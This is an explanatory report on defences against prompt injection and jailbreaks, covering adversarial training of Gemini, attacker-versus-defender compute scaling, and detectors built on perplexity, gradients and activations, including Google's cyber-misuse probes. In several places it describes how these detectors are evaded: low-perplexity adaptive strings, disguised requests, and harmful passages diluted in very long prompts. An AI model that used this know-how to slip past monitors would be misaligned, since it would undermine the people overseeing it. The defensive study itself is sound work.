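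Google DeepMind built automated attackers for these tests that try an injection, see how well it works and revise it. They can be run against any new version of the model or any new defence. The company first tried defences that don't change the model's weights, including spotlighting (putting markers around the retrieved text), self-reflection (asking the model to check its own behaviour) and a written warning in the prompt. According to Google DeepMind (2025), these defences lowered the success rate of basic attacks, but spotlighting and self-reflection became much less effective once the attacker adapted to them. Deep and colleagues saw the same pattern with written rules and markers in their 500-round tests.

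The company then turned to fine-tuning. It generated realistic scenarios in which a user asks for something and Gemini retrieves a document, and used the automated attackers to find injections that worked in them. It paired each attacked scenario with the reply Gemini should have given, and trained the model on these pairs. The desired reply generally carries out the user's request as if the injection weren't there. In the jailbreak experiments the model learned to refuse, but a refusal would be a poor response here because the user has done nothing wrong and still wants an answer.

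Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.0, which didn't have this training, with Gemini 2.5, which did. The average success rate of the automated attacks fell from 89.4% to 42.1%. The study calls this a 47% reduction, but that is the difference in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about 53%. Adding the written warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt reduced the success rate further. Google DeepMind also reports that the training had no significant effect on the model's performance on normal tasks.

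It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. A clean test would compare the same model with and without the training. Greater general ability does not obviously explain the improvement, though, since Howe and colleagues found in their experiments that larger models were not reliably harder to attack. The claim about normal tasks also comes from the company that sells the model.

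Even if the training accounts for all of the improvement, attacks on Gemini 2.5 still succeeded 42% of the time on average. This result does little to contradict the remark by Wang and colleagues that no major provider offered a robust model. However, the attackers could keep revising their injections, which makes this a harder test than a fixed list of attacks.

Google doesn't claim to have closed the gap since. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for the company's generative AI security team that prompt injection isn't a problem to solve once and move on from, because models are becoming more autonomous and reading a wider range of content. Gemini 4 Argon's much lower 2.3% in Gray Swan's tracker doesn't measure progress from the 2025 study's 42.1%, because the tracker uses different attacks. The tracker also doesn't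 separate the effect of training from other differences between models.

### Whether defenders can outspend attackers

If attackers can always search a little harder, the value of adversarial training depends on how much effort attack and defense each require. Howe and colleagues, most of them at the research non-profit FAR.AI, measured this on two families of open-weight models. Pythia was built for research and has ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 is stronger and more recent, and the team used versions with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

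Six of the seven tasks were classification: spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and comparing the lengths of two words. The seventh required the model to refuse harmful requests. The team preferred classification because an attack clearly succeeds if the model was right before it and wrong after it. Even tiny models can do most of these tasks well, which allows a fair comparison across a thousandfold range of model sizes.

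Size alone was an unreliable defence. On the film review task, the attack succeeded nearly every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on the word length task size made no difference.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computing power that they used more overall. Before adversarial training, an attacker using a millionth of the computing power that went into pretraining a Pythia model (its original training on general text) could succeed on half of the spam examples. After adversarial training that used just 0.001% of the pretraining computing power, an attacker with the same resources succeeded on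 under 10%.

Some of this robustness extended to attacks that the models had not trained on, including a version of the training attack with twice as many search steps and a weaker attack of another type. But it depended on where the attacker inserted the string, which in training had been at the very end of the email. When the string came near the end instead, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept much less. When it came at the beginning, no model kept its robustness reliably.

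To compare the two sides, the team plotted the computing power $A$ that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computing power $D$ that the defender spends on adversarial training. Both axes were logarithmic, so a straight line with slope $s$ means that

$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

for some constant $c$. If the defender doubles $D$, the attacker has to multiply $A$ by $2^s$. A slope of 1 would mean that both sides have to double their spending together. The measured slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker always needed less than twice as much. If the slope were 0.9, for instance, the attacker would need about 1.87 times as much, and if it were 0.5, about 1.41 times.

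Small differences in slope compound each time the defender's spending doubles. After ten doublings, the defender is spending 1,024 times as much. The attacker would need to spend 512 times as much with a slope of 0.9, but only 32 times as much with a slope of 0.5. The slopes were even worse for the defender when the training hadn't included that kind of attack. The published slopes are less favourable to the defender than the even exchange Gleave described in his October 2024 talk, in which a defender who spends twice as much makes the attacker spend twice as much.

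He also pointed out that adversarial training cost the defender orders of magnitude more than an attack cost the attacker. But the developer pays for training once and protects every later conversation, while the study counts the attacker's cost for a single email. A company facing millions of attacks might find this trade acceptable, but it might not suit a company that has to prevent even one successful attack.

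Howe and colleagues see some hope for defenders in the long run. As models grew, attackers needed more computing power relative to defenders. If this continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more computing power than defending it. That is an extrapolation from models of up to 12 billion parameters, most of them doing simple classification. The attacks also differed from those in real life. The strongest one used the model's gradients, which customers of a closed model can't see, and none used the persuasion and role-play that people use in jailbreaks. Gleave suspects that some persuasion-based jailbreaks could get worse as models become more capable.

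The study used a compute-intensive search over text to produce its training attacks. According to the study, methods like the embedding-space training of Xhonneux and colleagues find attacks with less compute, which might change the slopes in the defender's favour.

### Why a hardened model raises no alarm

Because the hardened Gemini usually just completes the user's task, the operator can't count attacks, trace the page they came from or suspend an account that keeps trying. (One example in the study does have the model warn the user.)

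Detection matters most against persistent attackers. Deep and colleagues' attacker made ten attempts per round, so a detector that missed 90% of them would still have flagged about one per round. A steady run of flags from one user would have given an operator good reason to look closer. If a model resists attacks without flagging them, the attacker can continue until something works.

When an attack succeeds, the hardened model gives no warning, and its reply may look normal. The model doesn't produce an attack score, so operators can't look one up afterwards or lower a detection threshold during a wave of attacks.

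Developers could train models to report every injection they detect. Such reports would be useful, but they would come from the model the attacker is trying to control. An injection that succeeds may well also stop the model from reporting it, so the reports would be least dependable for successful attacks. A probe or an outside filter can still detect an attack when the model follows the injection and doesn't report it.

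Adversarial training adds no separate checking step when the model runs. The developer does the extra work beforehand, and the model answers as quickly as before. The user also still gets an answer, whereas a detector that blocks the café page lets the attacker spoil the search. Adversarial training can cause false alarms too, as when Phi-3-mini refused harmless requests, but a model that learns to carry on with the user's task should refuse less often.

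Adversarial training can also strengthen a detector. Guard models are much like the classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained, so a company can put a guard through the same rounds of attack and retraining. The guard would flag attacks and be harder to fool, although the slopes they measured would apply to it too.

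## Three research detectors: perplexity, gradients and shifts in activations

A detector can flag attacks, which a hardened model does not do on its own. Researchers have built detectors that use a model's probabilities, gradients or activations, and each kind works best on different attacks.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

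$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "The café is open" the probabilities 0.1, 0.01, 0.5 and 0.2, each calculated from the tokens before it. The product of these numbers is 0.0001, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.0001, which is 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If the last token were instead a stray fragment with a probability of 0.00002, the perplexity would be 100.

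Some attackers use a program to search for a string of tokens to add to a forbidden request. The program picks tokens for their effect on the model's reply, and a basic search doesn't reward readable text. The result is usually gibberish in which each token is improbable given the ones before it, so its perplexity is high. A pupil's request for a story about a teacher reading out the answers and the line hidden in the café's page are both in ordinary English, so their perplexity is low.

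*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested perplexity filters on five open-weight chat models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. The attack added a machine-optimised string of 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. One filter measured the perplexity of the whole prompt. The other measured it in windows of ten tokens and flagged the prompt if any window exceeded the threshold, so that a long stretch of normal text couldn't hide a short strange one.

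The whole-prompt filter let through 1% of the attacks on one model and none on the other four, and the windowed filter let through none. But both filters detect strange text, whether or not it is harmful. The team set each threshold at the highest perplexity among the same kind of harmful requests without the added string, so plainly worded harmful requests passed by design.

Both filters also flagged harmless text. On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%, depending on which model supplied the probabilities. In the earlier example with 100 attacks among a million requests, a false positive rate of 8.9% would mean about 89,000 false alarms.

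A spelling mistake can raise perplexity sharply. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example using GPT-2, a small, old language model. "This film is good" has a perplexity of about 137, and "This film is goodd" has one of about 1,045.

Jain and colleagues thought rejecting one harmless request in ten would be "untenable", and suggested sending flagged prompts to another defence instead, such as a second model that paraphrases them. Paraphrasing tends to destroy the optimised string. On Vicuna, one of the models they tested, it cut the attack success rate from 79% to 5%, the same as with no attack. It also lowered scores on ordinary instructions by roughly 10% to 15%, depending on the model. If an operator paraphrased only the flagged prompts, most users wouldn't be affected by that drop.

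The team also tested an adaptive attacker, who used a program to search for jailbreak strings with low perplexity. These strings usually got past the whole-prompt filter, but the windowed filter still caught most of them. In the attacker's best setting, 52% succeeded against the models and 32% got past the windowed filter. Pushing the perplexity lower soon made the strings useless as jailbreaks. Defences for image classifiers had usually failed against this kind of attacker. Jain and colleagues attributed the difference to the weak search programs available for text, and warned that it might not last.

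Google DeepMind later tested a perplexity filter on injected emails. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text. *DecipherGuard* (2025) tested four guardrails, including a perplexity filter, and found that jailbreak techniques made them less successful as a group at stopping unsafe prompts.

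Perplexity is still used as a first check that takes little compute. *SoK* lists the perplexity filter among the guardrails that add negligible delay. Google DeepMind notes that the filter might need no extra computation, because a model already computes the necessary probabilities in normal use. Any other language model can also compute them, so a company that rents a closed model can run the filter at its gateway.

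### Gradients

A safety-trained model is unlikely to begin its reply to a harmful request with "Sure". Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, built a detector that calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. For a prompt $x$ and weights $\theta$, this is the gradient

$$g(x) = \nabla_\theta\left[-\log P_\theta(\text{Sure} \mid x)\right].$$

The weights never change. The team conjectures that making the model answer "Sure" to an unsafe prompt would mean undoing its safety training, and that this takes a similar change whatever the prompt asks for. A request for a cake recipe gives a different gradient because there is no refusal to undo.

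The team used Llama-2 7B, an open-weight chat model, and set up the detector in three steps:

1. They took two unsafe prompts and two harmless ones, paired each with "Sure" and calculated the gradients.
2. They cut the gradients into about 2.5 million slices, each a row or column of one of the model's weight matrices. In each slice $s$, they averaged the gradients of the two unsafe prompts to get a reference $\bar{g}_s$.
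3. They kept the slices that best separated unsafe prompts from harmless ones. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, and they required the unsafe prompts' average similarity to the reference to exceed the harmless prompts' by more than 1. About 200,000 slices, or 8%, met this condition.

To check a new prompt, GradSafe pairs it with "Sure", calculates its gradient and averages the similarity over the set $S$ of kept slices:

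$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\cos\big(g_s(x),\, \bar{g}_s\big).$$

It flags the prompt if the score is above 0.25.

Xie and colleagues tested the detector on ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, and on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that look dangerous. They compared it with Llama Guard, a version of the same Llama-2 model fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples to recognise unsafe text. They also asked Llama-2 and GPT-4 whether each prompt was safe.

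| Detector | ToxicChat: precision | ToxicChat: recall | XSTest: precision | XSTest: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 75.3% | 66.7% | 85.6% | 95.0% |
| Llama Guard | 74.4% | 39.6% | 81.3% | 82.5% |
| Llama-2, asked directly | 24.1% | 82.2% | 50.9% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 47.5% | 83.1% | 87.8% | 97.0% |

On XSTest, Llama-2's gradients separated dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous far better than its direct answers did. The figures imply that the model wrongly called about 76% of the harmless prompts unsafe when asked directly, while GradSafe, which uses the gradients, flagged about 13% of them.

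The detector was built from only four example prompts, and the choice of examples mattered only moderately. When the team drew two unsafe prompts at random from a pool of ten, the area under the precision-recall curve on XSTest (roughly, the precision averaged over all thresholds) had a mean of 0.911 and a standard deviation of 0.042. With all ten it was 0.932. A version that also trained a simple classifier on the similarities did better still on ToxicChat. Using a fifth of the available training data, this version matched a Llama Guard model fine-tuned on all the data.

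The results provide less evidence about detecting jailbreaks than the paper's title suggests. Xie and colleagues use "jailbreak" and "unsafe" interchangeably, and XSTest consists of short, plainly worded prompts. ToxicChat does include some jailbreaks, and GradSafe missed a third of the dataset's unsafe prompts. The team didn't test GradSafe against an adaptive attacker, though they acknowledge that publishing the detector could help someone develop an attack on it.

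GradSafe also depends on the safety training of the model whose gradients it uses. On a version of Llama-2 without that training, the area under the curve on XSTest fell from 0.936 to 0.574, compared with about 0.44 for random guessing. The method therefore couldn't protect a model whose refusals someone had removed. It would probably also be a poor defence for the café assistant. Safety training doesn't teach a model to refuse to recommend a café, so the gradients for the reply "Sure" wouldn't show a refusal being overridden.

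As a rule of thumb, the backward pass through the layers takes twice as much computation as the forward pass over the same text, so checking a prompt this way roughly triples the work of reading it. The computer also has to keep the intermediate results in memory until the backward pass has used them. Keeping only the selected slices saves storage and speeds up the comparison. Xie and colleagues ran their experiments on four graphics cards and don't report the time per prompt. The check happens once per prompt, so it would add relatively little work to a long reply but a lot to a short answer about several long web pages.

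GradSafe's advantage over Llama Guard is less impressive now, because the first version of Llama Guard scored far below the best guard models in the comparison by Wu and colleagues. In the original tests, GPT-4 also did slightly better than GradSafe on XSTest. GradSafe's method may still be useful for screening the examples that customers upload for fine-tuning, as Xie and colleagues propose, because the delay from a backward pass matters less when nobody is waiting for a reply. For live traffic, *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in recent work towards monitoring activations, which needs no backward pass.

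### Shifts in activations

Reading any web page changes the café assistant's activations. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, found that reading an injected instruction changes them in a recognisable way. Their method, TaskTracker, records the activations after the model has read only the user's request $u$, and again after it has also read the outside text $x$. It then subtracts one from the other:

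$$\Delta_\ell = h_\ell(u, x) - h_\ell(u).$$

Here $h_\ell$ denotes the last token's activations at layer $\ell$, which can depend on all earlier tokens. A linear probe turns the difference into a score, $\sigma(w \cdot \Delta_\ell + b)$. Users can ask for anything, but subtracting the activations after the request alone lets the probe score what the café pages added, even if its training data included no similar request.

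Before each reading, the team added a prompt asking the model to list the requests it was about to carry out. The prompt was meant to strengthen the trace of any instructions, and the model didn't have to write the list. When models did write the list, they often gave generic answers or invented requests, so their lists were a poor guide to which instructions they had detected. In a later experiment on one model, Mistral 7B, the linear probe worked just as well without the added prompt.

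Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probe on data that contained no real attacks. They took paragraphs from a question-answering dataset, paired each with a question as the user's request, and inserted a second, harmless task, such as a trivia question or an everyday instruction, at the start, middle or end of some paragraphs. The training set had 418,110 clean examples and the same number with an inserted task. The test set had 31,134 of each, and its inserted tasks were of kinds absent from the training set, including harmful requests, programming tasks and known jailbreaks.

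The team trained separate probes for six open-weight models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The AUC was between 0.62 and 0.83 at the earliest layer, and by layer 15 it was between 0.989 and 0.999 for every model. Training on 5% of the data gave almost the same result as training on most of it.

A probe that responded only to a sudden change of subject could also score well on such a test. To check this, the team made examples in which the injected question was about the same paragraph as the user's question, and the AUC in the middle layers was still 0.999. They also wrote clean paragraphs with the same questions worked into the prose, in the style of "you may be wondering what the capital of France is". Probes on the early layers were close to chance at telling these from real injections, while those on the later layers had an AUC of 0.989 or more.

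The harder comparison used about 13,000 examples from a non-public dataset with longer documents, several languages, code and subtler injections. The probe in this table reads activations from Phi-3 14B, a Microsoft model. Prompt Shields is Microsoft's text classifier, and most of the researchers worked at Microsoft.

| Detector | AUC on the main test set | AUC on the harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.996 | 0.934 |
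| Activation probe, retrained on similar data | not tested | 0.989 |
| Prompt Shields | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.974 | 0.728 |

Prompt Shields had trained on data similar to the harder set, so its lead over the original probe there isn't surprising. Once the probe had comparable data, it did better. This suggests that activations contain information that a text classifier misses, but that the probe needs training data similar to the inputs it will receive in use. That need would have been hard to see from the main test set alone. Even with an AUC of 0.99, a detector can raise many false alarms when attacks are rare.

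The clearest source of false alarms is harmless text that contains instructions. The team asked a model to summarise 1,000 logs of people talking to ChatGPT. They used a second kind of probe for this test, a small network that scores text by a distance, where a larger distance is more suspicious. On Mixtral, clean paragraphs had an average distance of 0.55 and attacked ones 1.57. The harmless chat logs averaged 1.15, closer to the attacks. When the user's request included a forceful warning to ignore any instructions in the log, the average fell to 0.54. An assistant that summarises emails with to-do lists could have the same problem, and an operator may need to word the prompt carefully to avoid it.

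Abdelnabi and colleagues take this result as a sign that the probe responds to instructions the model is likely to act on. But in another experiment, they let the models answer and checked whether each had carried out the injected task, refused it or not mentioned it. The distances were about the same in all three cases. A flag therefore indicates that the text probably contained an instruction, but is little help in telling whether the attack worked.

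That could help an operator with an adversarially trained model, since the probe might detect injections that the model ignores. However, the team didn't test models trained this way. If the training leads a model to treat injected instructions as mere data, as the forceful warning seemed to do with the chat logs, it might also weaken the signal.

The researchers tested only two ways of evading the detector. In one, the injected text was presented as a step in the user's own task, and in the other it included an instruction to keep the new instructions secret. Both stood out about as clearly as ordinary injections. Some long jailbreaks gave a weaker signal than short instructions, and the researchers expected that adaptive attackers might exploit this. They included the method in a public contest of adaptive attacks and later published a dataset from the contest in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi,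 Fay and colleagues, 2025). *BASIS* (2026), a newer detector, reads the model's attention (the part of each layer that mixes in information from other tokens) while the model processes the input. Its tests are much more demanding than the two hand-written evasions because they include automated attackers that optimise an injection against the model and the probe at the same time.

TaskTracker assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so it doesn't detect jailbreaks that users type themselves. With the added prompt, it requires two extra passes through the model, one of them short, but no text generation. Without that prompt, it adds almost no computation. Google now uses probes on Gemini's activations to detect cyber misuse, so the broader approach is no longer limited to research.

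The researchers didn't test whether a probe still works after further fine-tuning of the model. They suggest keeping a separate, unchanging model just for detection, which could also be smaller. That would turn the detector into a proxy-level filter. It would be easier to maintain, but it would measure the smaller model's reaction to the text, which might differ from the protected model's.

### GAVEL's readable rules

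A probe's score doesn't explain why the probe flagged something. A probe trained on a broad category can also learn the wrong features. Rozenfeld and colleagues give the example of a detector trained on hate speech that flags harmless discussions of ethnic cultures. Their system, GAVEL, instead detects narrow concepts in the activations and uses written rules to combine them.

They call these concepts cognitive elements and use 23 of them, including "threaten", "build trust", "create content", "taxation" and "payment tools". For each element, the team had GPT-4.1 write about 300 short examples. They told the protected model to think about the concept while revising each example, and recorded its activations as it did so. They then trained a small neural network to estimate the probability that each element was present at each token.

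A rule combines elements using "and", "or" and "not". The rule for phishing, in which a message tricks someone into giving up private information, is

$$\text{create content} \land (\text{click or enter} \lor \text{provide or give} \lor \text{personal information}).$$

Here "click or enter" and "provide or give" are actions the model's text tells someone to take. The rule for a scam in which the model impersonates a tax office is "threaten" and "taxation". GAVEL usually checks the whole conversation, so the elements can appear in different messages. When a rule matches, the operator can stop the model, replace its reply or alter its activations, and can see which tokens triggered the rule.

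An operator who wants an adjustable threshold can give each rule a score. For a rule that requires all of $k$ elements, the score is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

$$S = \big(P(c_1)\,P(c_2)\cdots P(c_k)\big)^{1/k}.$$

If both elements of the tax rule have a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9. If "taxation" has 0.9 and "threaten" only 0.01, as in ordinary advice about tax, the score is about 0.09.

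Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. For each, they used 100 harmful test conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. The table gives averages over the nine kinds, with Mistral-7B as the protected model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful conversations caught and the share of harmless ones allowed through. The plain activation classifier learned the nine categories directly.

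| Detector | AUC | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 96% | under 1% |
| Plain activation classifier | 0.97 | 92% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.87 | 93% | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.69 | 69% | under 1% |

The plain classifier reads activations, as GAVEL does, so comparing their results gives the best evidence for splitting categories into smaller concepts. The classifier's false positive rate on phishing was 35%, higher than its average, while GAVEL's was close to zero.

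GAVEL's false positive rate was higher in other tests. On 1,000 everyday conversations from two public collections, it flagged 8.8% of those from one and 0.8% of those from the other. The higher figure is about the same as the average for the windowed perplexity filter. In a separate comparison of which activations to read, the chosen method flagged 14% of harmless e-commerce conversations and 9% of the harmless ones in the racism category, although the main results give 0% for both. The near-zero rates therefore depend on the data and the setup.

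GPT-4.1 also wrote both the training examples and the test conversations, which may have made the test easier. For a test on outside material, an automated tool wrote new elements and rules for samples from three existing benchmarks. GAVEL caught 97% of the examples about political risk and about 94% of the hate speech.

Reading activations helped most when the text concealed what the model was doing. GPT-4, when told what to look for, matched GAVEL on undisguised conversations. After the researchers diluted the harmful content with harmless chat, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% for delusional thinking and 15% for election content, while GAVEL still caught more than 85% in every category. In another test, a model slipped self-promotion into medical advice, much like the café assistant's biased recommendation. GAVEL caught 73% of these cases and GPT-4 caught 24%. However, GAVEL's rule for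 these cases combined "build trust" with healthcare, so it might also match what an honest doctor says.

The election rule combines "create content" and "electoral politics". It suits an operator that wants no election material at all, but it could stop a pupil from getting help with an essay about an election. Because the rules are written out, an operator can find problems like this by reading them and can change the rules without retraining anything. With an ordinary probe, the same problem would be hard to find among thousands of weights.

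The same rules and example texts also worked on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, though each model needed a new detector trained on its own activations. A detector trained only on English examples caught at least 86% of harmful conversations in Spanish and Mandarin in the four categories tested. GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds that Mistral-7B took for each token, an increase of less than 1%.

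No published attack on the concept detectors has yet tested these results. Rozenfeld and colleagues accept that an attacker might get harmful behaviour from a model without activating the matching elements. They argue that this would be hard, because a tax scam, for example, is unlikely to work without a threat, but they leave the test to future work. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals*, which covered the method's presentation at the 2026 Black Hat security conference, described the method as still a research project.

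## Google's activation probes for cyber misuse in Gemini

Google runs activation probes in the public version of Gemini to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the Google DeepMind research behind them. The team considers training a model to refuse too weak a defence on its own. Checking every request with a second language model could double serving costs, while a probe adds very little. The main difficulty was very long prompts, where a simple probe trained on short prompts missed nearly every attack.

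### Why cyber requests are hard to sort

Attackers and defenders ask similar questions. A programmer who wants to fix the weaknesses in a piece of code needs the same list as someone who wants to exploit them. One example labelled harmless in the study's data asks how the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company, exploited a flaw in widely used software. An example labelled harmful is "How do I execute a SQL injection attack", which a student on a security course might also ask. Security experts labelled these examples, but the team suspects that wrong labels explain some of the errors it measured.

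Both kinds of question also resemble ordinary programming requests, which are far more common. The team therefore measured false alarms on harmless security questions, which it calls "hard negatives", separately from false alarms on ordinary requests. It accepts that a probe will occasionally flag a hard negative, but wants it almost never to flag an ordinary request, such as help with a spreadsheet formula.

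To compare detectors on a single scale, the team took a weighted average of their error rates on several test sets:

$$\text{overall error} = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Here $e_i$ is the error rate on test set $i$. The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. One extra percentage point of false alarms on a set of ordinary requests therefore counts as much as ten points of misses on a set of attacks. The result is useful for ranking detectors, but it isn't the share of requests a detector gets wrong.

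### Combining token scores in a long prompt

The simplest probe in the study is linear. It scores each token and takes the average over the whole prompt:

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w \cdot h_t,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the prompt $S$ and $h_t$ is the list of activations for token $t$ at a layer halfway through the model. The vector $w$ holds the probe's learned weights.

Suppose each harmless token scores −1, each token in a harmful passage scores 5, and the probe flags any prompt whose combined score is above 0. The table compares the average score with two alternatives, the highest single-token score and the highest average over any ten tokens in a row.

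| Prompt | Average of all tokens | Highest single token | Highest ten-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens, including a harmful passage of 20 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 100,000 tokens, including the same passage | −0.999 | 5 | 5 |
| 100,000 harmless tokens, one of which happens to score 6 | −1.000 | 6 | −0.3 |

As with the injected line on the café page, the average misses the harmful passage in the long prompt. The single-token maximum catches it but also flags the harmless prompt. The rolling window classifies all three prompts correctly, because a harmful passage fills a whole window, while a single stray token is averaged with nine ordinary ones. The windowed perplexity filter that Jain and colleagues tested works in much the same way.

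An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. In the team's version, a small neural network first turns each token's activations into a shorter list of numbers, $y_t$. The probe then uses two learned vectors, $q$ to decide how much each token counts and $v$ to score it:

$$f(S) = \frac{\sum_t e^{q \cdot y_t}\,(v \cdot y_t)}{\sum_t e^{q \cdot y_t}}.$$

The full probe adds up several such averages, each with its own $q$ and $v$. This helps with moderately long prompts, but enough ordinary tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones. If each harmful token had 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 20 harmful tokens would have over 99% of the total weight in the 40-token prompt but only about 3% in the 100,000-token prompt.

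Kramár and colleagues first replaced the weighted average with a maximum, which they call MultiMax. Low-scoring tokens can't dilute a maximum, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each token in a harmless 900,000-token prompt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, about 59% of such prompts would trigger a false alarm.

The probe that the team selected for further experiments combines attention with rolling windows. It computes the weighted average separately for every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result:

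$$f(S) = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}, \qquad a_j = e^{q \cdot y_j}.$$

Each sum covers at most ten tokens, so no amount of harmless code elsewhere in the prompt can dilute it. The probe can also run while Gemini processes the prompt, because it stores only the most recent values and the highest result so far.

### Short training prompts and long test prompts

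The team trained its probes on only 3,175 prompts, all either short or a few conversation turns long. It chose each probe's threshold using a separate validation set of short prompts. Because a probe's quality depends partly on its random starting weights, the team trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on the validation set.

The test data deliberately differed from the training data. The ordinary training requests came from one Google product and the ordinary test requests from another. The validation set contained no ordinary coding requests, while the short ordinary requests in the test set were all about coding and so looked more like cyber requests. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly public code. The long attacks had a short harmful request somewhere in that code.

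Other test sets contained conversations that gradually became malicious, known jailbreaks, and attacks from automated red teaming, in which one model tries to find inputs that defeat another's defences. For these attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised harmful requests. Disguising a request can accidentally make it harmless, so another model checked that the reply was at least as harmful as the answer a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

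The team compared its probes with proxy-level filters, which were Gemini models that it prompted to classify each request.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Automated red teaming missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
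| Attention probe, using the maximum after training | 1.88% | 43.97% | 0.0% | 3.94% | 21.93% |
| Selected probe, with rolling windows | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

Rolling windows largely solved the long-prompt problem. The selected probe missed 3.03% of the long attacks, while the plain attention probe missed 87.88%. Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes trigger too often on long prompts, but in their results the plain attention probe never flagged a long harmless prompt. The version that used the maximum caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

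The windows hardly helped against disguised requests. The selected probe missed 42.46% of the automated red-teaming attacks, only five percentage points fewer than the averaged linear probe. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many. Flash also did better on conversations that became malicious over several turns, missing 13.51% compared with 26.25% for the selected probe. The training data included only 41 such attacks, so more examples might help.

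Flash did worse than the selected probe on known jailbreaks, missing 8.74% of them compared with the probe's 2.41%. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, missed 55.41% of the long attacks, so having a language model read the text isn't enough to catch long attacks reliably.

The ranking of Flash and the selected probe also depends on the weights. In an earlier version of the analysis, a missed attack had a weight of 1 instead of 5, and the probe had a lower overall error than Flash, 0.88% against 1.32%. The team could lower the probe's false alarms by choosing a higher threshold, but couldn't do the same for prompted Flash because it outputs only a yes or no. At that threshold, however, the probe missed almost 70% of the red-teaming attacks. The team changed the weights because the miss rates were so high.

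Some of these comparisons rest on few examples. After the team removed long attacks that overlapped with the training data, 436 remained, so a miss rate of 3.03% means at most 13 missed attacks. The percentages for harmless multi-turn conversations about security are all consistent with a set of 61 conversations. The selected probe flagged 11.48% of that set and Flash flagged 19.67%, a difference of about five conversations.

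Even a false positive rate of 0.7% would be too high for automatic punishment. At that rate, and with the probe missing 8.58% of short, plainly worded attacks, only a little over 1% of its flags would be correct in the earlier example of 100 attacks among a million requests. The false positive rate on all of Gemini's traffic may be lower, because the short, ordinary test prompts were all about coding.

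### The cost of learning from long prompts

The team also tried training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts instead of changing the probe's design. This probe missed 1.34% of the long attacks, and its overall error was 2.38%, slightly lower than the selected probe's 2.64%. The ordinary design can therefore handle long prompts, but only if it is trained on them.

That training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. To train a probe quickly, the team saves the activations once and loads them all into its AI processors' memory, but long prompts produce too much data for this. If a model had 4,000 activations per token and used two bytes for each, a million-token prompt would take up 8 gigabytes. Even on a large cluster, the team had to keep moving data in and out of memory, and it wrote special software to do this.

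A large company could afford this once, but developers generally have to retrain a probe for each new version of a model, and they may want to try many designs. Kramár and colleagues generated and tested about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. That search would have been much more expensive if each design had cost 22 times as much.

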